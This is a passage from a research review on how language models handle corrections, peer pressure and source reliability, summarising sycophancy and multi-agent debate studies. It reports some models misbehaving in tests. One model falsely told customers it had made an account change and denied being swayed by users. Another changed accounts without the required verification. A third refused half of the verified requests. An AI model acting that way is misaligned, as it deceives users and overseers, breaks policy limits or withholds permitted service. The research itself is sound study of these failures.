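| The ledger and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule required the models to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It also required them not to count repeated reports of the same observation as separate evidence. It didn't favor either location.

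Restating the facts added no evidence, yet it made the two larger models use the histories much more. This counts against the idea that they had originally weighed the histories and found them unimportant. The further rise with the rule is harder to interpret, because the models may just have been following the instruction to consider past reliability. The 9-billion-parameter model still ignored the sources' records but followed a different part of the rule, and its response to whether two speakers had separate evidence rose from 36 to 58 points. Restating the facts doesn't always work, since in a separate test, giving Qwen3.8-27B the exact counts left its swap effect at zero.

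The tasks explain part of the difference between the two studies. Pradhan and Goley's models had to find the flaw themselves, often by calculation, whereas the Qwen models could read in the restated facts which source had done better. General distrust couldn't have produced the Qwen models' gains, because a model that distrusted both sources equally would have no reason to change its choice when their records were swapped.

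### Saying what a warning sign means

Teaching a model to spot persuasion tactics can worsen its judgement if it isn't also told that these tactics don't make a claim false. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed models on tactics common in false claims, such as appeals to fear. The models then rated, from 1 to 7, how believable they found claims about events after their training. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no reliable knowledge of some of these claims. Among those, it rated true claims 0.88 points above false ones without a briefing, but only 0.44 points above them after learning the tactics, because it had become more doubtful of true claims. When the briefing added that a persuasion tactic doesn't make a claim false, the difference grew to 1.96 points. A simple reminder to think about accuracy increased the difference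 by only 0.28 points.

The improvement may be smaller outside the experiment. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so some of the tactics may have served as signs of machine-written text. In a parallel experiment with 749 people, the full briefing didn't significantly improve their average judgment, though it helped with unfamiliar claims.

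Asking a model to record its doubts before answering can also fail. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

Developers could instead make the answer depend on the warning. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had AI models review papers with invented results. OpenAI's o3 gave acceptable scores to between 26% and 52% of the fabricated papers it had flagged for integrity concerns, depending on how the papers were written. The researchers then added a check for fabrication to the review and tested it on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. At least one of three reviewers raised a warning about 86% of the papers, up from 57% without the check, but the share accepted also rose,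 from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers.

Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper can be accepted. This would ensure that the warning affects the decision, but real papers flagged by mistake would need approval too. With the explicit check, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones.

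## Telling good corrections from bad ones

Many studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, report only how often models abandon correct answers under pressure. A model that never changed its answer, even when the correction was right, would get a perfect score on that measure, just as an AI reviewer that flagged every paper as fabricated would catch every fake.

Counting every change of answer as a failure penalizes models for correcting their mistakes. *FIGS* (2026) found that nine of 40 changes flagged as sycophantic under an earlier benchmark were valid corrections. Counting only the valid corrections a model accepts is also misleading, because a model that accepts every suggestion gets a perfect score. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) tested ten models on 600 four-option questions, and one of them, SmolLM3-3B, accepted every answer a user suggested,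 right or wrong.

### Discrimination and readiness to concede

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, separates how well an observer can detect a signal from how willing the observer is to report one. Here the signal is a challenger who is right. Let H be the rate at which a model yields to right challenges, and F the rate at which it yields to wrong ones. Discrimination (d') and readiness to concede (c) are then:

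d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that each challenge gives the model some conviction that the challenger is right, and that the model yields when this conviction passes a threshold. Conviction varies from case to case but is higher on average when the challenger is right. d' is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. c is how far the threshold lies above their midpoint, so it is negative for a model that yields easily.

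| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding model | 90% | 70% | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Reluctant model | 50% | 20% | 0 | −0.84 | 0.84 | +0.42 |

These two models are about equally good at telling right challenges from wrong ones, but very different in how easily they yield. As with truth bias, which one gives more correct answers depends on how often the other speaker is right. Suppose that in every dispute either the model or the challenger is right:

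| Share of challengers who are right | Yielding model ends up right | Reluctant model ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 78% | 56% |

If a share p of challenges are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d'. For a model with a d' of 0.8, that is −1.7 when 80% of challenges are right and +1.7 when 20% are. A higher d' helps in either case.

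Nee and colleagues use a simpler measure, selectivity, which is H minus F. It doesn't fully separate the two quantities, and it can rank models differently from d'. GPT-4o yielded to 80% of right suggestions and 8% of wrong ones, a selectivity of 72 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku yielded to 99.8% of right suggestions and 47.6% of wrong ones, a selectivity of 52 points. Their d' values would be about 2.2 and 2.9, which reverses the order. But Haiku's lead in d' depends on a rate very close to 100%, where small changes in the rate change z a lot. If it had accepted 98% of right suggestions, its d' would have been 2.1. Reporting H and F alongside any measure that combines them is therefore safest. The two error rates in *ClashEval* give the same information for documents.

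### Seven models under pressure

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct application of signal detection to vigilance. The researchers asked each of seven models about 1,860 questions, on subjects from law to mathematics, and repeated each question four times. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way every time, up to 150 that it got right and 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer where the model was right and for the correct answer where it was wrong.

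The user applied one of four kinds of pressure:

- plain disagreement, ranging from "I disagree with that" to "That answer is simply unacceptable"
- a claim of authority, ranging from working in the field to being a leading expert
- repetition of the same demand, up to five times
- a citation of a textbook, without saying what the book says

In a neutral control, where the user only asked the model to double-check, models changed 0 to 21% of their right answers and 3 to 40% of their wrong ones. Every model yielded more often under every kind of pressure.

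| Model | Disagreement: yields to wrong / right user | d' | c | Citation: yields to wrong / right user | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | +1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | +0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | +0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | +0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
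| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | n/a | n/a | 96% / 98% | n/a | n/a |

Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well between good and bad corrections, with a d' between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. They would have ranked last on a test that counted only accepted corrections, because they kept more than half of their wrong answers under plain disagreement. Llama yielded so often to everyone that its d' can't be estimated reliably. Llama has many times more parameters than the smallest Ministral model, so size alone doesn't prevent yielding.

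Stronger wording made little difference. Only Ministral 14B gave in more as the wording got stronger, and the GPT-6 models gave in less. Models that gave in were most likely to do so at the first challenge.

After each conversation, the researchers asked the model whether the user had led it to change its answer. Most models that had yielded to a wrong user said so, but Ministral 8B denied it 30% of the time. These figures are rough because human coders often disagreed about how to classify the models' explanations.

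### Citing a book the model can't open

Both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models were readier to concede when the user gave a citation than when the user simply disagreed. Of these five, DeepSeek had the largest shift in c (0.93) and GPT-6 Luna the smallest (0.23). The table shows a larger shift for Luna because the disagreement column includes conversations in which the user also claimed to be a student, a manager or a government regulator.

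Citations also lowered d' in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models, even though they gave the models an extra clue. Users who were right cited real textbooks, such as *Introduction to Algorithms*, while users who were wrong cited invented ones. A model that recognized the real titles could have used them to tell the two kinds of user apart, so citations should, if anything, have improved discrimination. When a user cited an invented book, DeepSeek gave up a right answer 97% of the time.

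Outside the experiment, people who cite a textbook may be right more often than people who merely object. If so, a model should yield to them more readily, but it has no reason to become worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones. The sensible response is to ask what the textbook says, but models asked clarifying questions in only 9% of conversations with a citation, compared with 19% of those with plain disagreement.

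### Yielding on answers and on actions

Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents that could change the email address on an account. The company's policy allowed this only if a system message confirmed that the customer had passed verification. The simulated customer claimed authority, cited sources, said that others agreed, or repeated the request, whether or not they had passed verification.

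Five models never made the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of verified requests. One of them was Llama, which had yielded on nearly every question. By the same formulas, each model's d' would be above 5. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses these formulas more generally to study when models act, counting an action as a hit if the model should have taken it and as a false alarm if it shouldn't have.

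The other two models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B made the change without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those 58 the customer had claimed authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified requests, and in another fifth it falsely told the customer it had made the change.

The researchers conclude that yielding on answers doesn't predict policy violations. That holds for this task, but the support agent had a written rule and a reliable message that settled each case, whereas the models answering exam questions had only their own reasoning. Llama might do much worse as an agent if it had to judge for itself whether a customer's evidence was good enough. All the support cases also came from one template.

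### An instruction to change only for good reasons

The researchers tried two additions to the system prompt. One warned the model not to simply agree with the user. The other, which they call evidence-gated revision, told it to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to re-check its answer, and to change the answer only if an argument or fact survived the re-check. They tested both on three models. These are the results when the user claimed authority:

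| Model | No instruction: yields to wrong / right user (d') | Warning | Evidence-gated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% / 61% (1.75) | 4% / 49% (1.68) | 1% / 32% (1.86) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% / 99% (n/a) | 79% / 97% (0.98) | 11% / 38% (0.93) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% / 88% (0.84) | 65% / 85% (0.62) | 78% / 87% (0.33) |

With evidence-gated revision, Llama mainly became less likely to change its answers. It discriminated between good and bad corrections about as well as it did with the plain warning, although the first figure in each pair, taken alone, suggests that the problem was nearly solved. GPT-6 Luna rejected more corrections with no reliable gain in d'. The checklist had a similar side effect, making models trust honest analysts less. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) likewise found that asking models to reason or reflect doesn't reliably reduce harmful changes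 while keeping beneficial ones.

The instruction worked most clearly for Llama when users cited sources. Llama accepted 70% of wrong corrections instead of 96%, while still accepting 97% of right ones, and its d' was 1.25, well above the 0.33 it reached with the warning. The experiment may understate what the instruction can do, because the users never gave the model good evidence, such as an argument or a checkable fact.

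### Wrong answers come from different questions

A model can have a positive d' without considering whether the challenger is right. The measure compares how often the model yields when its answer was wrong with how often it yields when its answer was right, and the questions it got wrong are usually harder. Suppose a model yields to 80% of challenges on hard questions and 30% on easy ones, whatever the challenger says. If 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right answers are on hard questions, it yields to 70% of challenges to its wrong answers (H) and 40% of challenges to its right answers (F). Its d' is then 0.78, close to the Ministral models' scores under plain disagreement.

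The neutral control suggests that some of the measured discrimination comes from the questions themselves. When asked only to double-check, DeepSeek changed 12% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. This gave a d' of 1.57, more than twice its score under plain disagreement. The figure is sensitive to small changes, since changing one of the 150 right answers would have reduced it to about 1.2. Still, the user's pressure seems to have made DeepSeek worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which it could partly do on its own.

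A better experiment would take each question the model got wrong and have the user push for the correct answer in one conversation and for a different wrong answer in another. A model that gives in just because a question is hard would do so equally often in both.

The way the questions were selected also makes it harder to compare models. GPT-6 Luna Pro gave consistent wrong answers to only 167 questions, compared with 631 for Ministral 3B, so its errors were probably on harder questions. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key, in which case the model was right to resist the correction. By keeping only consistent answers, the researchers also dropped between 14% and 33% of each model's questions, including many of those it was least sure about.

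The formulas also assume that conviction varies equally after right and wrong challenges. Suppose instead that its standard deviation is 1 after wrong challenges and 1.5 after right ones, and that its mean is one unit higher after right ones. With a low threshold, the model might yield to 75% of right challenges and 50% of wrong ones, for a d' of 0.67. With a high threshold, it would yield to 37% and 7%, for a d' of 1.17, although its ability to tell right challenges from wrong ones hasn't changed. This effect could exaggerate the lead of models that are reluctant to yield, such as GPT-6.

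Unequal variation probably doesn't explain the lead here. When the user kept repeating the demand, GPT-6 Luna Pro's c fell from 1.08 to −0.07, but its d' hardly changed (1.63 and 1.72). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes measures that allow for unequal variation, but they work best with confidence ratings. The models in the study by Basta and colleagues mostly stated a confidence between 83 and 99 even when they were wrong, so their ratings would have helped little.

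*Represented but misread* (2026) tests more directly whether the threshold and discrimination (d') separate. Models judged whether texts were written by AI, and were told that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. The higher share should lower the threshold for answering "AI" without improving discrimination. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers weren't nearly all the same, the threshold moved reliably every time and d' only three times. Treating the two as separate is therefore a good approximation, but not exact.

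### Comparing a model's beliefs with Bayes' rule

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unequal questions by asking the same question under three conditions. The model reads some evidence and gives the probability of an outcome, first with no opinion included, then with a named third person predicting that outcome, and then with the user predicting it. The log-odds shift from the second condition to the third measures how much more the user's prediction influences the model than the third person's does. The method needs no answer key, so it also works for moral judgements.

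The researchers also test whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. They ask it for the probability of the outcome before the evidence, the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens, and the probability of the evidence if it doesn't. If the model gives 40%, 60% and 30%, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the outcome after the evidence at 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. A model that gives 70% has reacted too strongly to the evidence. If the user's opinion then moves it to 80%, its error grows from 13 to 23 percentage points. If the model had given 50%, a small increase in response to the user's opinion would have brought it closer to 57% without any improvement in its reasoning.

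The results show that agreeing with the user generally increased error where models had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it where they had underreacted. A weakness of the standard is that it doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence. A user who has read the conversation may know something useful, yet any movement from the 57% toward the user's opinion counts as error.

The researchers also trained the smallest Llama model to give more consistent probabilities, in one version by having it imitate its most consistent answers (BayesSFT) and in another by rewarding the more consistent of two answers (BayesDPO). The table gives average log-odds shifts:

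| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Extra shift for the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT nearly removed the user's extra influence, but the model became much easier for a third person to sway. Measuring only the user's extra influence would miss this second change. *BASIL* also can't show whether a model recognizes a good correction, because a model with consistent but badly mistaken beliefs would score well.

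### How sure the model was and how hard the push was

De Marez and colleagues split a model's tendency to abandon right answers into two parts, its truth margin and the push toward a wrong answer. The truth margin is the logarithm of the right answer's probability, as the model estimates it, divided by that of a particular wrong answer. The push is how much pressure toward the wrong answer reduces this margin, and the model switches if the push is larger than the margin. A push of 2 therefore switches a model with a margin of 1 but not one with a margin of 3.

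Averaged over their 56 open models, wrong endorsements changed the answer at these rates:

| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| An expert | 55% |
| A user who is very sure | 47% |
| A random person | 46% |
| Nobody, but the prompt offers a reward for choosing it | 33% |
| A majority | 21% |
| A user who is very unsure | 17% |

Describing the user as a child or a professor changed fewer than 1% of answers when no answer was endorsed. The steady rise with a user's certainty is compatible with the weak effect of strong wording on the seven models, because a user's admission of being unsure is a real reason to discount the claim, whereas calling an answer "simply unacceptable" gives no more information than calling it "wrong". The low figure for a majority is harder to defend, since a majority's view is usually better evidence than one random person's.

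On the same questions, instruction training reduced the share of changed answers from 23% to 16% on average, though the benefit was unreliable in models below about 7 billion parameters. The trained models changed fewer answers because they had larger truth margins. Pressure shifted those margins about as much as it did in untrained models, relative to the spread of each model's margins.

This kind of resistance could have a drawback that the study can't detect, because it included only questions on which the model already preferred the truth. If training also makes a model surer of its mistakes, the model will resist good corrections just as firmly. De Marez and colleagues raise the reverse possibility that making an overconfident model less confident could make it easier to mislead.

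### Training models to resist and to accept

In 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both kinds of case. They had two small models debate trivia questions, generated several alternative replies at each turn, and followed each reply to see how many correct answers it led to. They then trained models to prefer the more productive replies, using equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting. The results for Llama 3.1 70B on new debates were:

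| Training | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training improved discrimination, raising d' from about 0.4 to 1.3 if every failure to keep a right answer counts as yielding. Prompts rarely produced such a gain. Training only for resistance nearly eliminated corrections and also failed to protect right answers, partly because some versions of the model stopped answering questions.

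Balanced training had drawbacks too. Mistral-7B kept 53% of its right answers instead of 25%, but corrected 59% of its wrong ones instead of 66%. On a separate test of resistance to misinformation, the balanced 70B model accepted false claims 23% of the time, compared with 61% before training and 15% for the model trained only to resist.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a balanced 8B model change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted its choice 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to compare how plausible two answers are, but not to judge the speaker.

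*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the balance harder to achieve. The researchers trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist a user's unsupported claim, to accept a reference note, or to do both. On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist reduced its yielding by 33 points but reduced its use of good evidence by 54 points. Training for both goals failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which resisted pressure best before training, had the most trouble improving on both.

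The two studies also test different abilities. In the trivia debates, right and wrong challengers used the same kinds of argument, so the model had to judge the answers themselves. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the unsupported claims were always wrong and the reference notes always supported the truth. A model could therefore get a perfect score by ignoring users and accepting every note, but it would then accept forged notes too.

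## When the speaker is another AI agent

The speakers in those trivia debates were language models. People who don't know a subject often show it by hesitating or misusing its terms, but an AI agent usually writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A listener can therefore learn little about the agent's competence from its style.

An agent's stated reasons can mislead too. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues had three copies of a model debate questions and studied the agents that changed their answers. They made each of these agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before it had written any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer matched the one the agent later wrote 65% of the time, compared with 22% for agents that changed their minds without reading anyone else's message. The gaps were smaller in two other small models. Many agents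 had apparently adopted another agent's answer before writing the argument for it. Another agent reading that argument may mistake it for independent support.

The speaker may also be a copy of the listener. Suppose a model gives option X a 10% chance, and a copy with the same information shares all its mistakes. The copy will say X about 10% of the time whether or not X is right, so hearing it say X shouldn't change the model's estimate. A copy can still catch a random error, and it is worth listening to if it has run a search or read a document that the listener hasn't.

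### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran the largest test of how models respond to a contrary answer, reported in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They asked 23 open models questions from MMLU (exam questions), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). Each model answered alone, then again after reading that other models had given a different answer, which the researchers had scripted.

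| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | about 74% | 37% | 9% |
| Right answers lost to one wrong peer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Lost to a wrong majority with one correct dissenter | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Lost to four wrong peers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Lost to a wrong group that claims to be certain | 19% | 48% | 58% |
| Lost to a wrong group that gives a one-line reason | 25% | 55% | 74% |
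| Wrong answers repaired by a unanimous right group | 60% | 70% | 94% |

The high figures for SimpleQA are less alarming than they look, because a model that is right 9% of the time should accept almost anyone's correction. Many of the lost GPQA answers were also lucky guesses. To reduce the effect of guessing, a separate analysis covered only answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 15% of these on MMLU and 34% on GPQA. Models that were more accurate on MMLU and GPQA gave in less often, but larger models gave in no less often than smaller ones.

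The peers were less persuasive when they claimed certainty and only slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026) seems to conflict with the result on certainty, because models answering clinical questions adopted a confident peer answer in 42% of cases and a hedged one in 14%. Both results can hold if a plain statement persuades more than either a confident or a hedged one. In the same clinical tests, a single peer naming an arbitrary wrong option persuaded the model in none of 20 cases, while two peers naming the same one persuaded it in 15 of 40. Support also seems to help agents keep right answers, since *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that they abandon them most often when no other agent agrees with them.

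Right groups moved Hussain and Nielbo's models more than wrong groups did. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reached the opposite conclusion with four smaller models and six peers. Unanimous wrong peers overturned 62.9% of right answers, and unanimous right peers repaired 51.5% of wrong ones. The paper reports a larger contrast because it measures each effect against a split group, where models abandoned 15.6% of right answers and corrected 32.7% of wrong ones. But three of the six peers in the split group gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already ahead in the baseline. This left less room for right peers to help and more for wrong peers to harm. Results also varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B followed wrong groups 96% of the time and right ones 98%, while Gemma-2-9B did so 18% and 5% of the time. The peers also had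 names like Mary and Jack, so the models may have taken them for people.

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models typically lose more right answers than they gain from peers. In its simulated quizzes, however, each peer has only a one-in-three chance of being right, whatever the model's own answer was. With peers that unreliable, even a model that judged advice fairly well could lose more right answers than it gained.

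### Standing firm or checking

Hussain and Nielbo also tried six ways of making models less conformist. The five that asked for an immediate answer all made models worse at accepting corrections. On MMLU, four of these also helped models keep their right answers, while the gain from the fifth was too small to be reliable. For example, an instruction to reflect raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected by 15.3 points. In terms of signal detection theory, the models' ability to tell good advice from bad stayed about the same (d' went from roughly 0.9 to 0.8), but they became more reluctant to change their answers (c rose from about 0.2 to 0.5).

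The sixth method asked the model to work through the question before answering. In the 20 MMLU subjects where answers can be derived, such as mathematics and physics, this increased the right answers kept by 7.2 points and the wrong answers corrected by 9.6 points, raising d' from about 0.9 to 1.4. It changed neither figure in subjects that depend on recall. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the general pattern, but someone who knew nothing of the study used the written rule to sort 56 of the 57 the same way. The likely explanation is that a derivation, unlike an instruction to stand firm, gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the group.

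### Copies that debate each other

Debate among AI agents is supposed to provide such checks, because each agent can find the others' mistakes. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 exam questions. A single copy got 75.1% right. On the questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate conditions:

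| | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| After reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| After seeing the others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| After seeing their answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

The agents changed 37% of their answers on disputed questions when simply asked to reconsider. Without this control, many of those changes would have looked like persuasion. Seeing the other agents' reasoning improved individual agents' answers, but the group's vote was no better than when each agent reconsidered alone.

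Hao and colleagues compared how often agents gave up right answers with how often they corrected wrong ones, adjusting for how many other agents supported each agent's own answer. They counted corrections only where at least one other agent was right. Agents who saw only the others' answers gave up 24% of their right answers and corrected 33% of their wrong ones. When agents also saw the others' reasoning, these figures rose to 32% and 40%, so the reasoning made them more likely to change both right and wrong answers. In 487 cases, an agent changed its answer only when it saw the reasoning, and 146 of those changes corrected a mistake while 166 introduced one.

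The number of peers with the right answer mattered far more. When the researchers fixed how many of an agent's four peers were right, the agent's accuracy was 5.6% with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In 49% of the 1,811 cases where an agent reconsidered alone and kept a wrong answer, none of the copies had offered the right one. These figures cover only questions on which the copies disagreed, so they exclude cases where all five started with the same mistake and had nothing to debate.

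Debate can also make agents agree without making them much more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had teams of five copies of a model estimate unfamiliar quantities. Two rounds of debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93%, but the average error only fell from a factor of about 178 to about 171. Batra and colleagues found that debate was at most about one percentage point more accurate than an initial vote, and that it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than having agents reconsider alone. Some models do much worse. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), when a Ministral model had the right answer to a hard arithmetic problem, it abandoned that answer 70% of the time after reading the work of other copies of itself.

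A user who sees five agents agree after a debate therefore can't tell whether each reached the answer through its own reasoning or some adopted it from another agent. Recording each agent's answer before it reads the others' would help, since those first answers can't be copies of one another.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Using different models instead of copies helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Errors in the answer key would also look like shared mistakes, but only a great many of them could explain these figures.

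Models make the same errors partly because they are related. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed more on wrong answers if they had the same developer or architecture. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so choosing advisers for their accuracy tends to make their errors less independent.

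*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. At that level, the average of all three forecasts is about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from different questions, and an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

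Comparing how models write may help identify more independent advisers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much text from two models had in common by compressing it together. Among 38 models, chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar text. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference on its own. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

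### The same answer under different labels

A model might reasonably weigh an AI's answer differently from a person's if one is more often right. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether models do this by showing 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers and changing only the peers' description. Without any description, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

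| How the prompt divided the participants | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed AI assistants somewhat more than humans. But the meaningless colours produced the widest gap, so beliefs about who is competent can't be the main cause. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate without a description fell to 6.7% and most of the effects of group labels disappeared.

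Another study suggests that language models trust humans no more than other models unless the prompt also calls the humans experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with unanimous answers from up to nine friends, experts or other language models. On reading questions, the models answered wrongly 10% to 12% of the time on their own and 16% of the time when nine other models gave the wrong answer. Nine friends had about the same effect, and nine experts raised the rate to 37%. When one friend and one language model disagreed and the model being tested changed its answer, it switched to the friend's answer only 28% to 40% of the time, depending on the subject.

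Labels have less effect on ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the models most biased against text labelled as AI-written lowered their agreement with it by less than 1%. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found no significant effect on how models judged the logic of comments. Ratings are also a poor guide to choices here. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that most models rated people as more trustworthy than algorithms but favoured the algorithm when they had to delegate a prediction.

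The clearest case of an unjustified label effect involves copies of one model. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) paired identical agents and marked each answer as the agent's own or its peer's. Neither copy has a better record, so Elga's equal weight view applies almost exactly, and an agent should side with each answer equally often on average. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B instead switched to its peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. When the researchers removed the marks, the split became 51% to 49%. The agent gave up right answers to a wrong peer nearly two-thirds less often, while it accepted good corrections only 15% less often. The marks made agents more deferential in 18 of 20 combinations of model and subject.

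### Learning which agents to rely on

If style and labels say little about an AI agent's competence, its past answers should say more. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models by rewarding right answers, in prompts that included five earlier questions with the answers of two peers. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers then changed who was right on the new question. For Qwen 2.5-3B, which solved 65% of the maths problems alone after similar training, accuracy was:

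| On the new question | Peers give only answers | Peers also give their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The peer with the good record is right | 73% | 87% |
| The peer with the bad record is right | 62% | 81% |
| Both peers are wrong | 5% | 49% |

A model that relied on the records would have done very badly in the second row, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they tested mostly ignored them. That may have been sensible when it could read the peers' reasoning, because reasoning on the new question is better evidence than five old answers. The collapse in the last row is harder to justify, although one of the two peers had always been right during training, so training had rewarded choosing between them. The researchers got better results by having a model describe each peer's reliability from the history alone before it saw the new question. Without extra training, this raised Qwen's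 accuracy on programming problems from 50% to 76% when peers gave only answers.

Even when a model knows how reliable its partner is, it has to decide when to check the partner's work. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with an imperfect partner. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner's work, verify it, help the partner or take over. The prompt stated the rules and the costs, including the cost of verifying, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost, including its effect on later decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

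The models' most consistent mistake was checking too much. In 32 scenarios where no check was worth its price, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought one 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 29 times. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046, and six of the seven models paid for it. Of the 108 unnecessary checks, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. Likewise, a model should look up a contested claim only if some possible result would change what it does and the expected benefit justifies the lookup.

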